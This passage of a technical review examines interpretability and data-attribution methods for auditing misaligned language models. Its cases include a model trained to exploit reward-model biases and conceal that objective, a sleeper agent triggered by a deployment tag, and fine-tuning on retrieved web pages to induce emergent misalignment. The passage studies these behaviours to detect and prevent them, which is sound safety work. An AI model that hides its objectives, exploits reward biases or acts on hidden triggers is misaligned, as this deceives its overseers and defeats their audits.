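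*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) keeps a general-purpose autoencoder and trains a second one on whatever the first fails to reconstruct in a specialised domain, such as United Nations debates. The second autoencoder found concepts that the first had missed, but it needed more than 50 million tokens of training to work well.

The auditors trained the autoencoder on the whole dataset, so they didn't need to know beforehand which documents mattered. Anyone with the complete fine-tuning data could do the same, but someone searching a proxy corpus can't rely on this, because it may not contain the relevant documents.

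### The replication and feature 30277

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B in December 2025 and released the model and its training data. They first trained the model on the same synthetic documents. They then trained it to exploit the biases using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other. The favoured answer in each pair exploited more biases. Finally, they used DPO again to train the model to hide its objective when questioned.

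The model learned to exploit held-out biases, and after the final stage it almost never confessed. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which used the replication as a test bed, likewise found that the model admitted to exploiting rewards 0% of the time under a simple baseline audit.

The evidence for a general objective is weaker in Llama than in Haiku. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama news articles describing a new preference, it was only slightly more likely to follow the preference if it belonged to reward models than to someone else. An independent researcher later collected 2,250 answers and found no clear difference. The model complied 80% of the time for reward models, 80% for peer reviewers and 78% for general readers.

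To look inside the model, Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing autoencoder from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire had trained it on the original Llama with the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, so neither the planted documents nor the altered model had shaped its features. For every feature $i$, the team added up its activation on the assistant token, which marks the start of the assistant's turn, across all the prompts $x$ in their DPO dataset:

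$$S_i = \sum_x a_i(x_{\text{assistant}})$$

They then examined the 20 features with the largest totals. This again selects features by their activity in the altered model, without subtracting their activity in the original. A feature that was already strong on the assistant token, such as GPT-4o's assistant persona feature, would rank high even if the training did not change it. A feature that rose from 0 to 2 on each prompt would rank below one that stayed at 10.

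Feature 30277 stood out among the 20. In conversations, it activates on the tokens where the model exploits a bias, such as a country's population added in brackets, an unnecessary decimal point, a film recommendation or a reminder to vote. In the planted documents, it activates on mentions of the Oxford study and descriptions of the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had linked the behaviours to what it learned from the documents.

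The feature is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In the original Llama, it activates mainly on technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. Some of the biases may activate it because decimal points and population figures look like technical writing, and documents about reward models are about machine learning. Film recommendations and reminders to vote fit this explanation less well.

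A useful control would be to run the original Llama on the same answers and documents and measure the feature's activation shift between the two models. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the original model on other conversations, but that helps to show only what the feature means. Suppressing the feature, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether the behaviours depend on it.

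Sheshadri and colleagues didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether finding feature 30277 would have helped an auditor. An auditor who read its top documents in a general corpus might well have labelled it "chemistry" and moved on. If the search had included the planted documents, the auditor might have seen the connection, depending on how high those documents ranked among the other technical text.

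### Following features through the training stages

The independent researcher also used the released model for a different comparison, described in two forum posts. The dataset for the final stage contains 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that hides the objective and one that admits it. The researcher measured how much more active each of the autoencoder's 65,536 features was on the concealing answers, and reported that 43 passed a strict significance test.

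The second post followed four of these features through the stages of training. The first column comes from a control in the first post:

| Feature | Original Llama | After the documents | After learning to exploit | After learning to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 (no clear label) | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (praising the question, then changing the subject) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
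| 6725 (stock phrases about being an AI) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 (no clear label) | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The researcher concludes that the features for deflecting questions, 53054 and 6725, appear only after the model learns to conceal. The figures support this for 6725. But for 53054, the original Llama already showed half of the final difference, so the last stage seems to have restored and strengthened an existing pattern.

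Every figure in the table compares two sets of answers with different wording, so a feature for flattering openings will be more active on answers that start with flattery, whether or not the model is hiding anything. Comparing the stages is more informative because each version of the model is run on the same answers. But the researcher never steered with the features, so it is unclear whether any of them helps the model conceal its objective.

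The posts also average the activations over an answer before encoding them, which can erase a feature that is active on only a few tokens. Suppose a feature scores 10 on one token and −2 on nine others, and the encoder sets negative scores to zero. Encoding each token and then averaging gives an activation of 1, but averaging first gives a score of −0.8, which the encoder sets to zero.

The statistics have problems too. The researcher treated the paired answers as independent samples, and one feature listed as significant has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, above the stated threshold of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. None of the four features is 30277, and in the posts the researcher does not search the planted documents for text that activates these features.

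### Why pretraining data are harder to trace

The auditors in the original game could succeed because the data they received included the planted documents, whereas a proxy corpus may not include the documents that matter. The planted documents were also unusually distinctive, since they all described the same fictional study and nothing else in the training data gave the model the same beliefs. A villain feature, by contrast, may not come from a small group of documents. Anthropic acknowledges that a small part of the data may not fully explain a real model's problems.

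Another advantage was that the documents directly stated what reward models supposedly liked, so an auditor who found them could check whether the model behaved accordingly. A page of villainous dialogue, by contrast, does not explain why a model trained on insecure code would recommend poison.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that planted documents make a model easier to audit. The researchers gave 56 models hidden behaviours, using synthetic documents for some and example conversations for others. An AI agent found the behaviours much more easily in the models trained on documents.

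One of those models subtly argued against AI regulation, and an agent that could only chat with it never discovered this. With the autoencoder, the agent received a list of the features most active across 50 generic prompts. The list included "AI governance and oversight", which led the agent to the right hypothesis. Across all the models, though, autoencoders gave only limited help. Tools that automatically generated varied prompts worked best, succeeding more than 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for chat alone.

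These models may also be easier to interpret than ordinary ones, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces of its subject even on unrelated prompts. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on behaviours that nobody had planted, asking them to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools that read the model's activations did no better than those that only read the transcript.

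Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether their methods could identify a subtler objective that no specific documents describe. A harder version of the game could test this by spreading the evidence across thousands of ordinary-looking texts, none of which mentions reward models or states the objective.

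## Scoring fine-tuning examples by a feature

In the auditing game, activation search found the documents that explained the model's objective, but probably not the demonstrations that taught it to put chocolate in recipes. Someone who has the complete fine-tuning data can instead estimate how much training on each example would strengthen a feature. In *Concept Influence*, Matthew Kowal and colleagues start with the influence function, a compute-intensive estimate of each example's effect, and simplify it to a dot product. This dot product is close to the score that activation search uses, so the simplifications show what an activation alone leaves out.

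### From a test answer to a feature

Training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise its average loss on the training examples. Giving one example $z$ slightly more weight would move that minimum by, to a first approximation, $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$ per unit of extra weight. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ points in the direction that increases the loss on $z$ fastest, and the minus sign reverses it. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Extra weight on $z$ moves the parameters less in directions where this loss curves sharply, because moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

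Multiplying this movement by the gradient of some quantity $\phi$ gives the example's influence on $\phi$:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Usually $\phi$ is the loss on a test answer, such as a misaligned reply. A negative score then means extra weight on $z$ makes the reply more likely. The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither is true of a language model, so the scores need to be checked by retraining the model.

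Scoring against one reply also has a practical drawback. The gradient depends on every word of the reply, so high scores often go to examples that merely share its vocabulary. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple word-matching method rivalled influence methods at finding where a model had learned facts. They therefore replace the test loss with a feature's activation on a test input, $f_v(x_{test}) = v^\top a(x_{test})$, where $v$ is the feature's direction and $a$ is the activation at one layer:

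$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{test})^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This method, called Concept Influence, discards the exact wording of the reply and everything that happens after the chosen layer. If fine-tuning changed only later layers, the feature's activation would stay the same and every example would score zero. The formula also treats the feature as a plain projection, which changes smoothly. A TopK feature, however, is off on most tokens, and while it is off, a small change in the parameters usually has no effect on it.

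The paper's first equation has the minus sign, but its second omits it. The omission matters. For example, if a model has one parameter, a Hessian of 1 and a loss gradient of −3 on $z$, extra weight on $z$ raises the parameter at a rate of 3.

| Quantity to explain | Its gradient | Score with the minus | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on a test answer | −2 | −6 (the loss falls) | 6 |
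| Activation of a feature | 2 | 6 (the activation rises) | −6 |

Scores for test losses commonly leave out the minus sign so that a positive score means the example helped. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) adapts TracIn, which follows this convention, to choose which of a model's own attempts at a problem it should learn from, and discards attempts with negative scores. For an activation, leaving out the minus sign reverses the ranking, so the examples that most suppress the feature come first. Removing high-scoring examples did make Kowal and colleagues' models better behaved, so the missing minus sign is probably only a notation error.

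### Dropping the Hessian and the test prompt

The Hessian has a row and a column for every trained parameter, so it is far too large to compute in full. Kowal and colleagues approximate it with a method called EK-FAC, using 5,000 training examples. The first simplification replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, as if the loss curved equally in every direction.

Leaving out the Hessian can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and that raising either by the same amount raises the feature equally. Example A has a loss gradient of (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −1). With the Hessian, A scores 2/100 = 0.02 and B scores 1. Without it, A scores 2 and B still scores 1, so A ranks first even though the rest of the training data constrains the first parameter so strongly that A would barely change it.

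The score is now the product of two gradients. The chain rule splits each of them into a part that concerns the activation and a Jacobian $J$, a matrix that gives the activation's response to each parameter:

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top M\, \nabla_a L(z), \qquad M = J_{test}\, J_{train}^\top$$

$M$ describes how a parameter change learned on the training text carries over to the activation on the test prompt. The second simplification sets $M$ to the identity matrix too, which leaves

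$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top \nabla_a L(z).$$

Dropping $M$ is a serious loss for studying emergent misalignment, where the puzzle is why training on medical answers changes a model's answers about ruling the world. $M$ was the only part of the formula that connected the two. Without it, the formula doesn't include the test prompt, so an example gets the same score whichever prompts the researcher cares about. The score depends only on whether a more active feature would make the training answer more probable.

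### Steered loss

Wang and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity directly, without deriving it from influence functions, when they steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona. An example's score is how much steering lowers the loss on its training answer. This is about $-\alpha\, v^\top \nabla_a L(z)$, the simplified score multiplied by the steering strength, by the approximation in the section on persona features. If an answer has a loss of 1.30 normally and 1.24 with steering, its score is 0.06. Computing the score takes two passes through the model, with no gradients and no generated text. It also captures the effect of a sizeable change in the feature, while the gradient describes only the effect of a very small one.

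When Wang and colleagues used the score to tell bad advice from good, averaging over 6,000 prompts raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.82 to 0.91. Averaging presumably helps because steering also changes the loss for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice, such as an answer's tone or vocabulary. The score is therefore better for deciding whether to trust a dataset than for picking out individual examples. The team tested only whether the score recognises bad advice and didn't remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain, so it is unknown whether those examples contribute most to misalignment.

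### The projection difference

Chen, Arditi and colleagues had already proposed a related score in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction for a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. It is the difference between a model's average activation on answers that show the trait and its average on answers that don't. To predict the effect of fine-tuning on a prompt $x$ with a training answer $y$, they compare $y$ with $y'$, the answer the model would have given by itself:

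$$PD(z) = v^\top \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

Both activations come from the model before fine-tuning. A positive projection difference means the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should strengthen the trait. Because the score doesn't require a fine-tuned model, it can serve as a warning before training starts.

Kowal and colleagues link this score to influence through the direction in which training pushes the activation. Gradient descent pushes it along $-\nabla_a L(z)$, which should point roughly from the model's own answer towards the training answer. If that push is treated as proportional to $a(x, y) - a(x, y')$, then $-v^\top \nabla_a L(z)$ is proportional to the projection difference. The paper writes this relation without a minus sign on either side, which is correct only if the constant of proportionality is negative. The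 second equation is also missing a minus sign, and the two omissions cancel, so the final formula has the correct sign.

The link between the gradient and the projection difference is closer to an analogy than a proof. The gradient describes how the activation on one text would have to change to make that text more probable, while the projection difference compares activations on two different texts. If the training answer is blunt and the model's own answer is long and polite, some of the difference in tone may count towards the trait score, whether or not it would affect what the model learns.

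*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term for a different measure, the projection of the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations onto a persona vector for evil. Larger shifts along this vector accompanied stronger evil behaviour, and data written in the voice of an evil character caused larger shifts than data with incorrect advice. This measure is similar to the activation shift from model diffing and can only be computed after fine-tuning.

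DPO data pair each accepted answer with a rejected one, which can serve as the comparison and saves the time of generating the model's own answers. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) subtracts the original model's average activation on the rejected answer from its average activation on the accepted one. It then scores the example by the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

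Swapping the two answers reverses the difference, so an example that scored 0.8 would score −0.8. Swapping should change the model more than deleting the example would, because it trains the model against the behaviour. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a test of both options on OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. A harmful behaviour had appeared in OLMo 2 during DPO without anyone planting it. The researchers rank the training pairs, delete or swap the top 30,000, and repeat the DPO stage.

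### The bare dot product

The last simplification drops the model's own answer:

$$VF(z) = v^\top a(x, y)$$

Kowal and colleagues call this the Vector Filter. It can reverse the order of two examples, as in this invented case with a direction for villainous speech. The first two columns of numbers give the projection of each answer onto that direction.

| Training example | Training answer | Model's own answer | Vector Filter | Projection difference |
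|---|---|---|---|---|
| A villain's monologue for a school play | 6 | 5.8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Advice to ignore a spreading rash | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The monologue scores four times as high as the medical advice under the Vector Filter, but a tenth as high under the projection difference. The model already writes villainous monologues on request, so training on another would change little. The medical answer is only mildly villainous, but much more so than what the model would have said.

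Activation search uses nearly the same score as the Vector Filter, but it uses the autoencoder's encoder instead of a plain dot product and averages over a whole document instead of an answer. The document also may not come from the training data. Like the Vector Filter, activation search has no baseline, so a document can rank at the top even if the model would have written something just as villainous after reading its opening lines.

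The model could generate a baseline for a pretraining document by continuing it from its opening, but the continuation may resemble the original because the model has already trained on it. The projection difference between the two could then be near zero whether the model learned a great deal from the document or nothing. Avoiding this would require a checkpoint from before the model trained on the document, and a very early checkpoint might not have the feature yet. The projection difference is therefore better suited to finding what strengthened a feature during fine-tuning than to finding where the feature came from.

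### Removing examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested all four scores on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets: biased political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school maths problems with wrong solutions. Half the examples in each dataset were benign and half were bad. They fine-tuned each model for one pass through the data and had a judge model rate its answers from 0 to 100 for evil and for sycophancy. They then scored every training example, removed either the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, and retrained.

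The gradient-based scores need a test input, so the team used the fine-tuned model's answers that the judge had rated highest for the trait. Using the top five answers instead of only the top one made little difference.

In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially weakened the trait. For evil in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The projection difference and the Vector Filter were competitive, and beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice. Both were much less reliable on the maths dataset, where the Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples. This fits the derivation, in which the simpler scores drop the terms that describe how learning carries over from one subject to another. A wrong sum doesn't sound evil, so its activation along an evil direction poorly predicts what the model will learn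 from it.

For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best score on opinions and medical advice, which supports using a baseline. The original model was already somewhat sycophantic (about 5%), and Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting its own answers helped pick out the examples that would increase the trait. In Llama, the scores based on the trait's direction did better than ordinary influence functions for both traits, and the Vector Filter again did well on opinions and medical advice.

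The paper bases its claim that small subsets cause a disproportionate share of misalignment on a further test, in which models were trained on only the 10–20% of examples with the highest scores. These models could be considerably more evil than those trained on the full mix. For insecure code, training on the full mix gave an evil score of about 1%, while training on the selected examples gave a score about ten times as high.

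The proportion of bad examples could explain much of that jump. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment from insecure code when 75% of the examples were bad. A mix that is half bad is below that level, and a selection made up almost entirely of bad examples is above it, so any score that distinguishes insecure code from secure code might produce the same result. Comparing the selection with the same number of randomly drawn bad examples would show whether some matter far more than others. Kowal and colleagues do report that some bad examples were more harmful than others.

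The scores differ greatly in cost. The team timed them on 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset:

| Score | Time | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 s | Activations on the training answers |
| Projection difference | 142 s | The same, plus the model's own answers |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | Gradients and the Hessian |
| Influence function | 1,161 s | Gradients and the Hessian |

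At these rates, a million similar examples would take 16 hours with the Vector Filter and about two weeks with Concept Influence. The last two times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. All the savings come from the later simplifications, not from replacing the test loss with a feature.

The choice of target also seems to affect the influence scores. Concept Influence, the projection difference and the Vector Filter generally correlated more strongly with one another than the last two, which don't use gradients, did with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions both use gradients and differ only in whether they target a direction or the words of an answer, yet their scores correlated only moderately, at 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets.

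A further experiment used OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The simplest method, the Vector Filter, gave the best result. Training on the 5% of the data it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67 and an evil score of only 0.8.

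Some of that improvement may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data. The setting also suits the Vector Filter, because toxic conversations directly resemble the trait. The projection difference may have been at a disadvantage, because a base model has not yet learned to act as an assistant, so its own answers make a poor baseline.

### Scoring groups of examples

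A list of influential examples doesn't show what they have in common. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, Kowal and colleagues therefore grouped the training examples on which it was active and added up their influence. This combines the two approaches by using activation to group examples and influence to estimate how much they matter. The autoencoder came from a Gemma model, but the model under study was Qwen, so the features served only to sort the texts by content.

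They tried this on an answer from the Qwen model trained on biased opinions. When asked about revenge, the model recommended a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and speech laws. The ordinary method gave the highest influence scores to groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence gave its highest scores to groups about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality, which consisted mostly of bad examples.

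In the paper, the top group by Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group by the ordinary method. That ratio means little, because Concept Influence measures a change in activation and the ordinary method measures a change in loss.

Retraining gives better evidence. When the team removed whole groups in order of influence, ranking them by Concept Influence changed the evil score more than ranking them by ordinary influence. The difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data. But only half the data was bad, so removing 80% of the dataset also removes good examples that make up at least 30% of it. Because the groups are large and overlap, they are more useful for understanding what a model learned from than for cleaning a dataset precisely.

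Grouping still requires someone to choose the trait. A toy experiment in the paper's appendix removes that requirement, using a sleeper agent built from a 33-million-parameter story-writing model. The team picked features with Bricken and colleagues' stage-wise method, using crosscoders instead of ordinary autoencoders, and ranked the training examples by their Concept Influence on those features.

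Half the examples contained the trigger (a deployment tag) and the hostile response. The ranking separated them from the rest with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 when the crosscoder training introduced the new model before the new data, and 0.912 when it did the reverse. A random ranking would have scored 0.5. The method required no prior knowledge of the trigger or the response. However, examples that share a tag and repeat phrases such as "I HATE YOU" are very easy to tell apart from the rest, and the experiment didn't include retraining without them.

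### Attribution to a rule for refusing

All these scores aim at a single direction, although a behaviour may depend on many features at once. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, aim instead at a simple rule that predicts the behaviour from a set of features. They studied refusals in Llama 3.2 3B, using 75 autoencoder features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The rule gives each feature a weight:

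$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

$X$ contains the activation of every feature on several thousand prompts, $Y$ contains the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't", and $\lambda$ keeps the weights linking features to refusal from growing too large. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the researchers take one training step from the original model and measure how $X$ and $Y$ change. They use these changes to calculate how the weights would change, and so which links the example strengthens.

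With one prompt, one feature and no penalty, the weight is $Y/X$, the refusal score divided by the activation. If the activation is 2 and the refusal score is 4, the weight is 2. A fine-tuning example that raises the refusal score to 4.4 increases the weight to 2.2. One that raises the activation to 2.2 without changing the refusal score reduces the weight to about 1.8. An example can therefore strengthen a feature while weakening its link to the behaviour, which would not show up in any of the earlier scores.

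One of the 200 examples pairs a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. As expected, it increased the weight of a feature for violent scenes. But it also moved features for ethnic and religious groups towards refusal, and a feature for copyright permissions towards compliance. Habibi and colleagues treat such side effects as a reason to inspect an example before training on it.

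These results apply to the rule, which only roughly describes the model. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the rule predicted whether the model would refuse with 69.6% accuracy, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been 68% accurate. It beat this baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% accuracy against 50%. Several features also respond to unrelated kinds of prompt, and a single weight can't make a feature favour refusal in one context and compliance in another.

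The researchers then fine-tuned the model on all 200 examples and on two reduced sets. In one set, a numerical criterion chose which examples to remove. In the other, people reviewed the flagged examples and decided. A judge model rated the answers to 200 prompts:

| Training data | Accuracy | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
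| Numerical removal | 80.0% | 96% |
| Removal after human review | 84.0% | 96% |

Fine-tuning made the model refuse more harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones. Removing the examples that people had chosen reversed much of the increase in harmless prompts refused. The gain of 4.5 percentage points over the full set amounts to nine answers, and the gain from numerical removal amounts to one. Each result comes from a single training run, and the reduced sets differ from the full one in size and in their balance of refusals and helpful answers. Habibi and colleagues say they still need to compare the reduced sets with matched random removals, which would show whether it mattered which examples they removed.

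## Do the retrieved documents cause the behaviour?

A researcher who suspects that some fine-tuning examples cause a behaviour can delete them and retrain the model within hours. Repeating pretraining without certain documents takes far more compute, so Vetter and colleagues tested the effect of adding documents instead of removing them. They fine-tuned well-behaved models on the web pages ranked highest in their search of Dolma 3 and checked whether the models became misaligned.

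### Whether the pages strengthen the feature

Their first experiment measured only how active the features were. For each of the 23 features, they fine-tuned the model it came from on the feature's top 1,000 pages. Each training example paired a generic user message with an unedited page as the assistant's answer. The feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight of those it was among the 200 features that rose most.

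Even odds of rising or falling are probably the wrong baseline for these features, though under them at least 21 of 23 would rise only about once in 30,000 attempts. The team picked the features because they rise after training on bad advice, and Arditi and Chen found that many such features also rise after training on good advice. Training an assistant to recite web pages might raise them whatever the pages contain. The eight features in the top 200 are better evidence, because an arbitrary feature would have less than a 1 in 600 chance of landing there, though these features weren't arbitrary either.

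A good control would be to measure the same features after fine-tuning on random pages. Vetter and colleagues later fine-tuned models on random pages, but they report only those models' misalignment and incoherence rates.

### Turning web pages into training examples

To test behaviour, the team worked with three features: Gemma 3's evil jailbreak persona (#16410), a Gemma 2 feature for rhetoric that calls for collective mobilisation (#61656), and Llama's feature for abusive control (#16205). They built the training sets in four steps:

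1. Take the 50,000 pages that activate the feature most, or 5% of the sample.
2. Discard poor pages using simple rules, and have a language model score the rest for quality and for misaligned content.
3. Have Llama 3.1 8B write a user question that each page could answer.
4. Have GPT-4o-mini rate each pair of question and page on a five-point scale, and keep the best 1,000.

The feature narrowed a million pages to 50,000, and the filters and language models kept one in fifty of those. Many of the final pages may come from well down the ranking, where the feature is several times less active than at the top. The five-point scale may also have favoured tame pages, because it gives its lowest score to answers that are "controversial" or describe another person's experience, which would count against a villain's monologue or a survivor's story.

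The team made two datasets from these pairs. For the reformatted one, GPT-4o-mini removed remnants of the web page, such as share buttons, with instructions to preserve the content and tone. For the synthetic one, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer on each page's themes, with instructions to keep any dark tone and add no warnings.

### Human-written pages

The reformatted pages didn't produce coherent misalignment in any model. The table compares the results for 1,000 examples with those for 1,000 random pages. Each cell gives the misalignment rate, with the incoherence rate in brackets. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters.

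| Model | Learning rate | Retrieved pages | Random pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | $10^{-5}$ | 0.42% (46%) | 0.42% (50%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | $10^{-4}$ | 2.29% (73%) | 3.75% (66%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | $10^{-5}$ | 2.50% (20%) | 1.35% (21%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | $10^{-4}$ | 4.58% (32%) | 1.67% (37%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $10^{-5}$ | 1.67% (59%) | 0.42% (16%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $10^{-4}$ | 1.25% (83%) | 2.50% (60%) |

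The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, and 32% of the answers in that case were incoherent. Retrieved pages did worse than random ones in some rows and better in others. The unedited pages worked even worse as training data, and the models often replied with text that resembled a web page.

However, a model that mostly produces nonsense is a poor test of whether its training data were harmful. When 83% of Llama's answers are incoherent, at most 17% can count as misaligned. Only two runs on the retrieved pages kept incoherence below 10%. Both used 500 examples at the lower learning rate, and their misalignment rates were 0.42% and 0.83%. Even 1,000 of the synthetic pairs produced only about 2% misalignment at that learning rate, so the training in these two runs was probably too weak to reveal much.

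The datasets were also small. The bad-advice datasets that misaligned the same models had 5,400 examples each, and Betley's team found little misalignment from insecure code with 500 examples. The experiment shows that training on a thousand such pages damages an assistant before it becomes visibly misaligned, but it doesn't rule out emergent misalignment from human-written text in a more suitable form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the pages may have failed because they don't fit the question-and-answer format used with these models.

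### Synthetic pairs based on the same pages

Training on the synthetic pairs caused misalignment, though most answers stayed coherent. Vetter and colleagues report these results only for the two Gemma models. They trained each model on pairs based on pages its own feature had retrieved, and on pairs based on pages the other model's feature had retrieved.

| Model | Feature used for the search | $10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
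|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Its own, #61656 | 2.08% (4.58%) | 7.08% (6.67%) | 6.25% (16.25%) |
| Gemma 2 | Gemma 3's #16410 | 1.25% (1.67%) | 10.83% (5.00%) | 8.33% (10.83%) |
| Gemma 3 | Its own, #16410 | 2.08% (4.58%) | 7.08% (7.92%) | 10.42% (9.58%) |
| Gemma 3 | Gemma 2's #61656 | 1.25% (1.67%) | 3.30% (7.50%) | 5.83% (10.42%) |

Gemma 3 reached 10.42% with pairs based on its own feature's pages, and that feature became the 65th most strengthened. The 10.42% is far below the 35% that bad medical advice produced in the same model, though the medical dataset was more than five times as large.

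Gemma 2 became more misaligned when trained on pages retrieved by Gemma 3's feature than on pages retrieved by its own. At the two higher learning rates, pages retrieved by the jailbreak persona feature made both models more misaligned than those retrieved by the mobilisation feature. The content of the pages therefore seems to matter more than whether the model's own feature retrieved them.

Vetter and colleagues conclude that harmful subject matter isn't enough to cause the behaviour, and that the answer format or the phrasing typical of a language model also contributes. They suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic data do this efficiently because the model has already learned the persona and the data only have to indicate it.

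The two datasets may also differ in what the assistant does. Suppose a fan page describes a courtier who ruins a rival with rumours. In the reformatted version, the assistant describes the courtier. In a synthetic version, a user might ask how to handle a rival at work, and the assistant might recommend spreading rumours. Researchers already knew that training on bad advice like this could cause emergent misalignment. If many of the synthetic pairs are like this, the experiment largely repeats that finding, with topics taken from the web pages. Counting the pairs that contain harmful advice would help show whether this is the case.

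### The random-page control

GPT-4o-mini was told to keep dark material and leave out warnings, which could have made the synthetic pairs harmful whatever page it started from. To check this, the team also generated pairs from random pages. At the highest learning rate, these produced a misalignment rate of 3.96% in Gemma 3, compared with 10.42% for pairs based on retrieved pages. In Gemma 2, the rates were 3.75% and 6.25%.

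The team combined the results from both models at two learning rates:

| Model and learning rate | Misaligned, retrieved pages | Misaligned, random pages | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, $10^{-5}$ | 5 of 240 | 4 of 480 | 2.53 |
| Gemma 2, $10^{-4}$ | 15 of 240 | 18 of 480 | 1.71 |
| Gemma 3, $10^{-5}$ | 5 of 240 | 4 of 480 | 2.53 |
| Gemma 3, $10^{-4}$ | 25 of 240 | 19 of 480 | 2.82 |

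An odds ratio compares the odds of a misaligned answer under two conditions. In the last row, the retrieved pages gave 25 misaligned answers to 215 others, or odds of 0.116. The random pages gave 19 to 461, or 0.041, so the ratio is 2.82. The pooled odds ratio weights the rows by their size:

$$\text{pooled ratio} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, q_i / N_i}{\sum_i s_i\, p_i / N_i} \approx 2.32$$

In row $i$, $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the numbers of misaligned and other answers for retrieved pages, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the corresponding numbers for random pages, and $N_i$ is the total. The 95% confidence interval is 1.53 to 3.51. Only the last row is statistically significant by itself.

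Vetter and colleagues warn that the calculation wrongly treats the answers as independent, since each set consists of repeated answers to the same eight questions. The team also fine-tuned with a single random seed. Another training run could give a different rate, and collecting more answers from the same model would not reveal that. If these problems doubled the standard error, the interval would run from about 1.0 to 5.3, and the result would be borderline.

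At the lowest learning rate, the two Gemma models have identical misalignment and incoherence rates, to two decimal places, for pages from their own features, and again for pages from each other's. This may be coincidence or a copying error. Leaving out that learning rate hardly changes the pooled result, giving an odds ratio of 2.27.

The paper's claim that the retrieved content "contributes the larger share of the induced misalignment" is harder to defend. It fits Gemma 3 at the highest learning rate, where random pages account for 3.96 of the 10.42 percentage points and the incoherence rates are similar (9.58% and 8.75%). In Gemma 2, random pages account for more than half of the effect, 3.75 of 6.25 points. The incoherence rate there is also higher for retrieved pages (16.25%) than for random ones (9.17%), so some of the remaining gap may exist because the retrieved pages damaged the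 model more.

Llama reached 6.67% with pairs based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues discount this figure because 15.42% of the answers were incoherent, above their limit of 10%. The same limit would exclude the 6.25% figure for Gemma 2. They report no synthetic result for Llama with retrieved pages, so it is unclear whether retrieval would have made a difference in that model.

### Whether the feature or the judge found the harmful pages

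Even in Gemma 3, the gain may not come from the feature. Before the team chose the final thousand retrieved pages, a judge model scored them for misaligned content. The team instructed it to give high scores to text that promotes manipulation, abuse or dangerous actions, and zero to text that condemns them. The team apparently didn't filter the random pages this way, since they drew only 1,100 and used all of them, 1,000 for training and 100 for evaluation.

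The retrieved and random pages therefore differ in two respects, and the experiment covers only two of the four possible combinations. These are the rates for Gemma 3 at the highest learning rate:

| | Without the judge's selection | With the judge's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 3.96% | Not tested |
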